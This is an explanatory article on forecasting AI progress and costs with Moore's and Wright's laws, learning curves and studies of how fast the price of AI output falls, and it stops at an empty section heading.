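# Forecasting AI Hardware and Software with Learning Curves and Rates of Improvement

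## What improvement-rate models are and how they came to be applied to AI

An improvement-rate model is a formula for how quickly a technology gets better or cheaper. The forecaster estimates the rate from the technology's past record and assumes that it will persist. The approach works only because many technologies have improved by a roughly constant percentage each year, or each time the total number of units ever made doubled. The yearly pattern, known as Moore's law, goes back to a 1965 article on computer chips, and the production pattern, known as Wright's law, goes back to a 1936 article on the cost of aeroplanes. Researchers have since found similar patterns in dozens of other products, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now extrapolate such trends for chips, algorithms and the performance of AI systems.

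### Wright's law

Theodore Wright was director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, an American aircraft manufacturer. He began studying how cost varies with quantity in 1922, as Colasuonno (1967) recounts in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, and published his result fourteen years later. He was not alone: Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, finds the same idea prominent in military procurement at least a decade before Wright's article. In modern notation the law is

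C(N) = C(1) · N^(−b)

where C(N) is the cost of the Nth unit, C(1) the cost of the first, and b a positive number that depends on the product. (Wright used the average labour hours over all units built so far. Later analysts mostly switched to the cost of the latest unit.) Doubling N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether production goes from 2 to 4 or from 2,000 to 4,000. The learning rate is the percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b).

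Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, reports that in aircraft assembly the fourth plane typically took 80% as much direct labour as the second. Engineers call this an 80% curve. Its learning rate is 20%, and its b is 0.32.

Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber in Seattle, which Mishina examines in *Learning by New Experiences*, shows both how Wright's law works and where it fails. The five planes that Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure had dropped to 15,316. A fit of Wright's formula to the monthly data gives b = 0.472, which means that labour per plane fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output. But after Boeing began to wind the programme down, labour per plane rose, reaching 21,357 hours in December 1944. The formula cannot account for this rise, because cumulative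 output never falls.

The formula describes a correlation, and its cause is open to dispute. Practice on the shop floor and economies of scale are both possible causes, but Mishina points out that they are very hard to separate statistically because monthly output and cumulative output usually rise together. According to Thompson, Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve. Wright also assumed that nobody made major design changes during production, and he had little data, with the longer of his two series covering fewer than 150 planes.

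There is also a mathematical reason to expect only approximate agreement. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, tested whether cost follows a single power of output. According to Colasuonno, he argued that total cost can do so only if all its components share the same exponent. Components generally have different exponents. An earlier study by Werner Hirsch had found learning rates of about 13% for machining and 25% for assembly. Suppose each accounts for half the labour in the first unit. After ten doublings of output, machining, which improves more slowly, makes up about 81% of the labour per unit, and the learning rate for the whole product has fallen from 19% to 15%.

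### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, also wrote about cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Moore observed that adding components to a simple circuit makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. Past some point, though, defects spoil too many circuits and the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

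Moore based his prediction on a line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. He expected the rate to hold in the short term and called it "a bit more uncertain" beyond that, but saw no reason why it should not last ten years. He revised the prediction in 1975, the museum notes. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives Moore's prediction as a doubling every two years.

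Generalized to any technology, Moore's law reads

q(t) = q(0) · e^(kt)

where q is some measure of performance, t is time in years, and k is the improvement rate. For a cost, which falls, the same formula applies with a minus sign in front of k, or equivalently q can stand for output per dollar. A doubling every year means k = 0.69, and a doubling every two years means k = 0.35.

Moore's original claim was about the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip. "Moore's law" came to cover computing speed as well because smaller transistors also turned out to be faster and to use less power. The value of k depends on which property of chips is measured. The same 1965 article predicted that the manufacturing cost per component would fall to a tenth in five years, which gives k = 0.46, compared with 0.69 for the component count.

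*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) notes that the early success of Moore's law led the Semiconductor Industry Association to adopt it in a formal roadmap. Some of the law's later regularity may therefore reflect companies working to a schedule.

### Why the graphs have logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the two formulas shows why this is convenient:

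ln q(t) = ln q(0) + k·t

ln C(N) = ln C(1) − b·ln N

Moore's law is a straight line with slope k when performance is plotted on a logarithmic axis and time on an ordinary one. Wright's law is a straight line with slope −b when both axes are logarithmic. A change in the rate of an exponential trend shows up as a bend on a logarithmic axis. It is hard to see on ordinary axes, where the trend stays near zero for most of its history and then rises steeply.

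The drawback of a logarithmic axis is that it makes large errors look small. On an axis that spans six powers of ten, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two misses by only 5% of the graph's height.

### Converting between rates

If k = 0.36, the technology improves by a factor of e^0.36 = 1.43 in one year, a gain of 43%. The doubling time is (ln 2)/k = 0.693/0.36, or about 1.9 years. Over ten years, the technology improves by a factor of e^3.6, or about 37.

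The rate k is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor, so a 43% annual gain gives k = ln(1.43) = 0.36. Equivalently, k is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years.

Converting a learning rate to a yearly rate requires knowing how fast cumulative production is growing. If the learning rate is 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls by 20% every two years, so k = 0.223/2 = 0.11, a drop of about 11% a year. If cumulative production doubled every year, k would be 0.22.

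Published figures in "per cent a year" are ambiguous, because some authors mean k and others mean the annual gain. Farmer and Lafond use both in one paper. They describe a two-year doubling as "an annual rate of about 40%", which is the annual gain (k would be 35%), but their table of technologies lists logarithmic rates, which correspond to k. Both usages are valid, but someone who reads k = 0.36 as an annual gain of 36% will forecast a 22-fold improvement over ten years instead of a 37-fold one. The difference is small for technologies that improve slowly.

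### From chips to other technologies

The semiconductor industry supplied evidence for both laws. In the 1960s, the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) was trying to explain why its clients' larger competitors had lower costs. According to BCG's *The Experience Curve*, the firm based its version of Wright's law on evidence from semiconductors, which had a wide variety of products and growth rates. "Experience curve" became a common name for the law.

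Moore's law spread in a similar way. Other people noticed that hard drives were also improving exponentially, although they depend on different physics from transistors. John Lienhard, Heebyung Koh, Christopher Magee and others then examined products unrelated to computing. Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began in 2003 by asking how other technologies compared with Moore's law. Many of them, he told MIT News in *Patents forecast technological change*, "weren't going as fast". His group later tried to infer rates of improvement from patents.

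The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, gathered many of these records in its Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators developed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used cost and production data on 62 technologies to compare six proposed laws, Moore's and Wright's among them. Farmer and Lafond drew most of their data from the same source. A few of their estimates, with the conversions worked out, show how widely the rates differ:

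| Technology | k (fall in cost) | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly gain in output per dollar | Doubling time of output per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 57% | 132% | 0.8 years |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 44% | 79% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 39% | 65% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 10% | 11% | 7 years |
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 2% | 2% | 35 years |

The percentages are most ambiguous in the top row, where "84% a year", "57% a year" and "132% a year" are all defensible descriptions of the same trend.

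The transistor figure is close to the 0.46 implied by Moore's 1965 cost prediction, which was a guess about the next five years.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because the data did not show a statistically significant improvement. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no clear trend, and the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose. Farmer and Lafond also chose their data mainly by availability, so the sample may not be typical of technology in general. This leaves the modest hypothesis that many technologies improve exponentially, each at its own rate, and that the forecaster has to measure each rate separately.

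### What a forecaster of AI has to track

An early success came from chess. In the first edition of their AI textbook (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward and extended the line. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, this correctly predicted that world champion Garry Kasparov would be defeated in 1997. Chess has a numerical rating scale that everybody accepts. Most other AI forecasts tried to predict something much vaguer, such as "machine intelligence", and fared worse.

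In AI, a model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the model does better on example data or practice tasks. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word or a piece of one. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one basic calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Forecasters count the FLOP used to train a model and rate chips by how many they perform per second.

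Progress in AI then has three inputs, each with its own trend.

- Hardware means the chips that do the calculations, and the usual measure is price-performance, the computation per second that a dollar of hardware provides.
- Spending means the money that developers put into computation.
- Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns and produces its answers. As they improve, it takes less training computation to reach a given level of performance, and algorithmic efficiency measures this saving.

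Capability is the result: what the finished model can do, as measured by test scores or by the length of the tasks it completes.

By 2020, people had separately extrapolated several trends in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list forecasts based on the computation used for landmark models, investment in large projects, and the decline in computation needed to repeat an earlier result.

The inputs combine by multiplication. Spending times the computation that each dollar buys gives training computation, and training computation times algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. Since the quantities multiply, their improvement rates add:

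k(effective compute) = k(spending) + k(hardware) + k(algorithms)

This holds as long as developers use their chips equally hard and for equally long each year. In a hypothetical example, if spending doubles every year (0.69), price-performance every two years (0.35) and algorithmic efficiency every year (0.69), then effective compute grows at k = 1.73. It therefore grows by a factor of 5.7 a year, doubling about every five months.

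The split is useful because its parts can change independently. For example, investors can cut off spending within a quarter without affecting algorithms that have already been published. Forecasters also have to establish from data how effective compute relates to capability, because arithmetic alone can't convert one into the other.

### Compared with expert opinion

The usual alternative is to ask experts. One formal way to do so is the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questionnaires in the hope of reaching an informed consensus. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s.

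Farmer and Lafond criticize expert forecasts for two reasons. First, experts share information, follow one another and sometimes have a stake in the answer. For decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. Second, the accuracy of such forecasts is very hard to determine in general. Journalists' picks of promising technologies may also be unreliable. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* forecast poorly, and suggests monitoring how technologies become economically feasible instead.

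An improvement-rate model has explicit assumptions: the choice of measure, years and curve, and the belief that the rate will continue. Anyone who disagrees with one can change it and recompute the forecast. Forecasters can also test the model by hindcasting, which means fitting it only to data from before a past date and scoring its predictions of what came next. Forecasters in this field have long measured their errors, which lets planners put error bands on forecasts. According to Colasuonno, RAND economist Armen Alchian found that an industry-wide curve predicted labour for the first thousand aircraft of a type with an average error of about 25%. Curves for individual manufacturers reduced the error only to 22%.

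The method still requires judgement. Someone has to choose the measure and the curve, and Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* that success depends on choosing a suitable curve and that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best. An expert may also know of a reason a trend is about to break, which a line fitted to past data cannot show. Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert judgement and statistical models side by side. The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed about AI largely agreed, though they were somewhat more hopeful about the statistical models.

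## Choosing what to measure, with the price of AI output as the example

Before fitting a rate, a forecaster has to decide which number to track. A computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price, and Nagy and colleagues concede that no single number captures its performance. They chose inflation-adjusted cost per unit because it applies to many technologies.

Published estimates of k for the price of AI output range from 0.07 to nearly 7, largely because researchers have measured different things under that name, so the choice of measure matters. By contrast, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites evidence that k is roughly the same for different measures of one technology.

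### Requirements for a usable measure

A measure has to describe the same function throughout. Singh and colleagues divide technology into domains, each a set of inventions that serve one function using one body of knowledge. If the function changes partway through a series, the slope reflects both the improvement and the change in function. A record of AI progress that switched from answering general-knowledge questions to writing software would jump or stall at the switch, regardless of how fast the technology was improving.

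The unit has to stay the same too. Nagy and colleagues included only data series that kept the same functional unit, and still warned that a transistor on a modern chip may perform quite differently from the separate transistors of earlier decades. Likewise, a million tokens from a 2026 model can do work that a million tokens from a 2022 model could not, so the price per token understates progress, although it overstates progress when newer models use more tokens to reach an answer.

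A good measure is also what engineers call intensive, meaning that it does not grow merely because the product is bigger. A battery twice as large stores twice the energy without any advance in batteries, so energy per kilogram is a better measure than total energy. Test scores are not intensive, because a developer can raise them by building a larger model or letting it work for longer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated the size of this effect on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. It converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), since a percentage cannot grow exponentially past 100. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% is about one unit. Among models with the best combinations of score and price, scores rose by 1.30 units a year, but by only 0.68 with the price of running the test held constant, so about half of the apparent progress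 was associated with higher spending.

Finally, the data should consist of record-setting products, meaning those that no earlier product had beaten. Singh and colleagues define the long-run rate by the records of a whole domain. A single product line often levels off, so a forecaster who fitted only that line would predict the end of progress just as a rival design took over. Fitting every product on the market also distorts the rate, because many makers were aiming at something else, such as speed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 5.3-fold a year when they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and 3.8-fold a year when they included all models.

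### Candidate measures for AI

Each of the usual measures answers a different question.

| Measure | What it can forecast | What it cannot forecast alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | How much computation a budget will buy | What the computation will achieve |
| Computation per joule of energy | The electricity that a given amount of computation will need | The purchase price of chips |
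| Training computation for a fixed result | When developers with fewer chips can reproduce a known capability | When a new capability will first appear |
| Price for a fixed result | When a task that AI can already do becomes cheap enough to hand over | When AI will first do a task, or what the task costs the provider |
| Test scores | Results on the same test, until scores near the ceiling | Usefulness outside the test, or cost |
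| Task length | When AI will complete longer tasks of the same kind | Whether using AI for them will be affordable |

Forecasters can combine measures to fill some of these gaps. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, modelled the longest tasks that AI completes for less than a set fraction of the human cost, using fractions from 1/4 down to 1/32.

### From the price of tokens to the price of results

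Developers sell AI output to other companies through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software query another. They charge by the token, at one rate for the tokens a model reads and another for the tokens it writes. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) applies the list prices of 10 November 2026 to a basket of one million tokens read and 200,000 written. The basket costs $0.20 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and $16 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

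This 80-fold spread is a poor guide to the cost of completing a task. Researchers from three American universities and Microsoft ran models through more than 6,800 tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Spending on AI Is Becoming Almost Impossible for Businesses to Budget*. In 32% of cases, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. In one example, which may have been an anomaly, Google's Gemini 3 Flash took nearly 1,000 steps, cost $14 and failed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a higher list price, succeeded in 85 steps for $1.

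Anyone estimating how fast AI gets cheaper has to decide what the buyer is paying for and how to compare models of different quality.

The simplest estimate uses two prices. In November 2022, a model that matched the 64.8% score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B matched that score for $0.07 per million tokens. Libnanews takes both prices from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. The price fell 286-fold in 23 months (1.92 years), so k = ln(286)/1.92 = 2.95, or about a 19-fold fall each year.

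Two points are not enough to tell whether the price fell steadily. If it had kept falling at the same rate until November 2026, a million tokens at GPT-3.5's level would cost $0.00015. The cheapest model in Libnanews's comparison, GPT-6 Luna, lists at $0.10 per million tokens read. This doesn't refute the projection, because the comparison includes no model as weak as GPT-3.5. The absence of such models suggests that companies eventually stop selling a given level of quality as better models replace it.

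A study by the research institute Epoch AI, featured in its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, applied the same idea to several pass marks, using prices from April 2023 to March 2025. The median price fall was 50-fold a year (k = 3.9). *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the rate ranged from nine-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the pass mark.

### Pricing the whole test

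Gundlach and colleagues priced the whole test instead of the token. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and took the cheapest provider of each model. They then multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch's own test runs. For GPQA Diamond this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They fitted

ln P = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂ · t

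where P is the price of running the test, s the score and t the time in years. The second term holds quality constant, so k = −β₂.

For record-setting models, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but this estimate used only 13 data points, and its interval ran from a 32-fold fall to a modest rise. The paper's headline range is a 5- to 10-fold fall a year, or k between 1.6 and 2.3.

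Over the same period, the price of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of a given amount of output falls tenfold but setting a new record takes a hundred times as much output, the record costs ten times as much. A company that always buys the best model will pay more over time, even though last year's quality gets cheaper.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes a later Epoch study, which covers a longer period and looks for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (k = 2.6). It fell faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and slower for games, at 7- to 10-fold. The claim that this pace goes back five years is weaker, because the researchers extrapolated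 the values before 2023, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out.

Their results also cast doubt on the assumption that k is constant. When a score first becomes attainable, its cost falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. At the initial rate, the cost would fall 5,600-fold over two years, but if the rate slowed evenly from the first value to the second, the cost would fall about 350-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar difference, with prices falling 31-fold a year in their highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

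### Pricing everything on sale

Zhu asked a question closer to a statistician's measure of inflation: how fast does the price of AI fall across the whole range of models on sale? The data are 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, joined to a single capability scale built from 4,605 test scores. Zhu then fitted what economists call a hedonic regression,

ln p = α + β · θ + δ(t)

where p is the price per token, θ the model's capability and δ(t) an effect for each month. A fall in δ is a fall in price at constant capability.

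From January 2025 to July 2026, δ fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. The average list price rose by 0.07 a year, but rising capability lowered δ by 0.58, for a net fall of 0.51. When Zhu instead followed each model's own price over time, the fall was only 0.07 a year. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and tracking individual models misses almost all of that improvement.

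The 0.51 estimate is fragile. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu also suspected that six of the ten tests linking older models to newer ones had leaked into training data. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.998), but it lowered the rate from 0.75 to 0.35 under one correction for measurement error. This can happen because a price index depends on how far apart the models are on the scale, which can change even when their order does not.

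Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the revised paper of November 2026 withdraws the first version's result. Zhu had to apply token counts from one measurement in July or August 2026 to every earlier month, and the intervals include both a rise and a fall. So the paper does not establish that the price per task has diverged from the price per token.

### Why the estimates disagree

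| Source | Period | What it prices | Models included | Yearly fall | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libnanews, from the AI Index | Nov 2022 – Oct 2024 | Tokens at one score | Cheapest | 19-fold | 2.95 |
| Epoch AI | Apr 2023 – Mar 2025 | Tokens at fixed scores | Cheapest | 50-fold (median) | 3.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | A whole test | Record-setting | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6–2.3 |
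| Roodman and Bye | 2023 – 2026 | Fixed test scores | Cheapest | 13-fold | 2.6 |
| Zhu | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | Tokens at constant capability | All with scores | 1.7-fold | 0.51 |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found a slower fall in price than Epoch's token study did. They counted the extra tokens that newer models use, left out the market's first years, and had almost ten times as many models per test.

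The gap between Zhu and the others is harder to explain. Part of it comes from Zhu averaging over the market instead of following the cheapest model. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability, and that price fell by only 0.46 or 0.84 a year, depending on the threshold, still far below 2.6. Some of the rest is probably because older levels of capability get cheaper more slowly and Zhu's window includes the flat months of 2026. Zhu's data on completed tasks cover just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch's result.

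Tracking the cheapest model also introduces a bias, because the lowest price tends to fall as the number of models grows, even if nothing has improved. Only 14 models met Zhu's lower threshold in January 2025, compared with 268 in July 2026.

These differences can change a forecast by years. Suppose a result costs $1 today and we want to predict when it will cost one cent. Dividing ln(100) = 4.6 by k gives 1.2 years at Epoch's median token rate, 1.8 years at Roodman and Bye's rate, 2 to 2.9 years at Gundlach and colleagues' rates, and 9 years at Zhu's. The estimates based on the price of whole test results are the most relevant to a buyer who can switch to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu's rate is suited to adjusting economic statistics for the whole market.

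### Price and cost

All these studies measure what sellers charge. If price equals cost multiplied by a markup, then

k(price) = k(cost) + k(markup)

where k(markup) is the rate at which the markup shrinks. A seller that cuts its price from three times cost to one and a half times cost over a year adds 0.69 to k without any technical progress. Such a gain cannot continue for long, because the markup runs out.

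Roodman and Bye suggest that prices fell rapidly at first partly because the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep markups low. On GPQA Diamond, the price of record-setting open models fell 4.6-fold a year, against 5.3-fold for all record-setting models. On competition mathematics, the figures were 4.7-fold and 11.7-fold. They then subtracted 0.36 for cheaper hardware from the GPQA Diamond rate for open models (k = 1.53) and attributed the remaining 1.17, or 3.2-fold a year, to better algorithms.

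The split is only suggestive, because the intervals for open models and for all models overlap widely. When Gundlach and colleagues included open models that set no record, the GPQA Diamond price fell 1.2-fold a year, and the interval includes no decline.

Subsidies distort prices in the other direction. A company with patient investors can sell below cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, proposed adding AI companies' operating losses back into the figures, which he expected to make the curve much flatter. If the subsidies ended, prices could rise even as the technology kept improving. Shortages can also have this effect. Nagy and colleagues describe solar electricity becoming more expensive for some years, partly because materials did. A chip shortage could similarly push AI prices above their trend.

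List prices are also an imperfect measure, because large customers negotiate discounts that outsiders cannot see. Zhu notes that if those discounts have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than list prices.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the decision that the forecast is meant to inform, and the function it depends on. "When will AI be cheap enough to check our invoices?" calls for the price of a correctly checked invoice.
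2. Fix a standard of quality and keep it for the whole series. Count the cost of failed attempts and retries.
3. Divide out size and spending. If only a raw score is available, record what it cost to obtain.
4. Keep the record-setting products, using a rule chosen before looking at the results. Fit all the products as well, to see how much the rule matters.
5. Decide whether the question concerns price or cost. For cost, look for sellers with thin markups, and check for subsidies and shortages.
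6. Repeat the estimate with another test or another standard of quality. If k changes by more than its statistical error, carry the whole range into the forecast.

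## Choosing between time and production as the driver

After choosing a measure, a forecaster has to decide what to plot it against. Moore's law uses time and Wright's law uses cumulative production. The two usually describe the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ when production speeds up or slows down. To forecast how a collapse in investment would affect the price of AI, a forecaster has to choose between them or use both.

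### Six formulas

Let C be the cost of a unit, t the time in years, n the number of units made in a year, and N the total made so far. Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas, each with a constant B and its own fitted exponents.

| Law | Formula | What lowers cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | C = B · e^(−kt) | The passage of time |
| Wright | C = B · N^(−b) | Cumulative production |
| Wright, lagged | C = B · (N − n)^(−b) | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
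| Goddard | C = B · n^(−s) | The current scale of production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | C = B · n^(−s) · (N − n)^(−b) | Current scale and earlier production |
| Nordhaus | C = B · e^(−at) · N^(−b) | Time and cumulative production |

Goddard's law comes from a 1982 article, *Debunking the Learning Curve*, which attributed progress purely to economies of scale. If a factory doubles its output for a year and then returns to its old level, its unit cost goes back up under Goddard's law but stays lower under Wright's law because the extra units still count toward cumulative production.

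### Which law forecasts best

Nagy and colleagues had unbroken yearly records of cost and production for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. They tested each formula by hindcasting from successive past years, forecasting the cost in every later year on record. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs, so predicting double the true cost counted the same as predicting half.

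Nordhaus's formula was dropped because it overfitted, matching past data well but making large, erratic errors on later data. When time and cumulative production rise together, the fall in cost can be attributed to either one, and noise in the data may determine which.

The other five laws produced 37,745 forecast errors in total. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was worse over short horizons, and the formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen was worse over long ones, probably because its extra exponent also led to overfitting. For all five laws, the square root of the logarithmic error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year, which is the "2.5% per year" in the paper's abstract. If we start at 0.17 and use base-ten logarithms, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. The differences between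 technologies were about ten times as large as those between laws, so a forecaster gains little by choosing carefully among the formulas as long as production keeps growing as before.

The small lead of Wright's law is also less useful than it looks because the test used actual production figures. A forecaster has to predict production first, and any error in that prediction carries over into the cost forecast.

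*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for 51 technologies, based on relating yearly changes in cost to yearly changes in cumulative production. Wright's law was again slightly ahead, and when forecasts from one law were too high, forecasts from the other usually were too. This is only weak confirmation, because most of the data came from the same database. Lafond and colleagues note that an earlier test by Alberth had found Wright's law far better.

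### Why the two laws look alike

Devendra Sahal explained the resemblance in 1979. Suppose cost falls exponentially at rate k while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

C = C₀ · e^(−kt)

N = N₀ · e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for time gives t = ln(N/N₀)/g. Putting this into the first gives

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)^(−k/g)

If a technology's cost falls exponentially at rate k while its cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, its cost will follow both Moore's law and Wright's law, with a Wright's law exponent of b = k/g. This is true whatever is causing the cost to fall.

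Lafond and colleagues estimated k, g and b separately, which allows a check:

| Technology | k | g | k/g | b, fitted directly | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk drives | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM (computer memory chips) | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Solar modules | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |

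The agreement is close for most of these technologies, partly because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues found that the variance of yearly growth in cumulative production is approximately the variance for annual production multiplied by tanh(g/2), where g is the average growth rate of annual production. If annual production grows by about 10% a year and its growth typically strays from that by 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production strays by only about 2. Cumulative production therefore follows an almost straight line over time on a logarithmic axis, which makes its effect hard to distinguish from the effect of time.

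The exponent can take odd values when production grows slowly. Milk in the same data has b = 2.59, which implies that cost falls by 83% with each doubling of cumulative production, but at the measured growth rate a doubling would take about a century. The exponent also depends heavily on a guess about how much milk farmers had produced before the records began.

### When the forecasts differ

If a technology has k = 0.30 and g = 0.50, Wright's exponent is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.6), or 34%. As long as production keeps growing at the same rate, both laws predict that cost after five years will be e^(−1.5), or 22% of its starting value.

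Now suppose g halves to 0.25. Moore's law still predicts that cost falls to 22% of its starting value. Cumulative production grows by a factor of only e^(1.25) = 3.5 over the five years, so Wright's law predicts that cost falls to 3.5^(−0.6), or 47%. The Wright forecast is more than twice the Moore forecast.

This can happen without a crash in output. If annual production stayed at its current rate, cumulative production would also rise about 3.5-fold in five years. If g had instead doubled to 1.0, cost under Wright's law would have fallen to 5% of its starting level.

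To find out which law is right, researchers need cases where production did not grow exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues had too few of them. They suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, because other work had found that improvement in information technologies accelerates over long spans, which a constant k can't reproduce.

### Does production cause the fall in cost?

Even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not prove that making more units lowers the cost. The economist Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned about this problem in climate and energy models, which often use experience curves. One difficulty is that time and production can share the credit in any proportion. Under Nordhaus's formula,

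k = a + b · g

where a is the rate at which cost would fall without any further production. If k is 0.30 and g is steady at 0.50, the data cannot distinguish between a = 0 with b = 0.6, a = 0.15 with b = 0.3, and a = 0.30 with b = 0. These imply learning rates of 34%, 19% and zero.

The other difficulty is that low prices increase production. In Nordhaus's model, demand grows at its own rate d, and each 1% fall in cost raises the quantity sold by ε%. If production also grows exponentially, a regression of cost on cumulative production gives the exponent

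(a + b·d) / (d + a·ε)

This equals the true b when a = 0. But suppose production has no effect on cost (b = 0), while a = 0.30, d = 0.20 and ε = 1. Cost then falls at 0.30 and production grows at 0.50, as in the earlier example, and the regression gives a learning rate of 34%. If a government subsidized a doubling of production to cut costs by 34%, the extra production would not lower costs.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, looked for a period when prices did not determine demand and production did not grow smoothly. They chose American military production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs largely set demand, and output surged before it levelled off and fell. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours per car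 continued to fall more or less steadily. This is hard to explain by economies of scale. With Boeing's B-17, by contrast, labour per plane stopped improving when production slowed.

They estimated the effects of time and cumulative production together in three sets of data:

| Data | Series used | k per month | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 0.066 | 14% | 33% |
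| Unit costs of munitions | 523 | 0.008 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by military branch | 7 | 0.008 | 7% | 54% |

The paper concludes that time and production contributed roughly equally. After accounting for both, it finds that the current level of output had a negligible effect, which is evidence against Goddard's law.

The exact split between time and production is uncertain. In the contract-price regression behind the table, neither effect is statistically significant on its own, and the effect of production disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The labour figures may partly reflect factories replacing workers with machines. Prewar production is also a rough estimate. For aircraft, the authors assumed that it equalled 20% of wartime output. They found that other plausible assumptions could raise time's share to about 70%. Still, the large labour data set gave similar results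 under several methods, so the study is better evidence that production matters than a good fit to an ordinary experience curve would be.

### Progress before production

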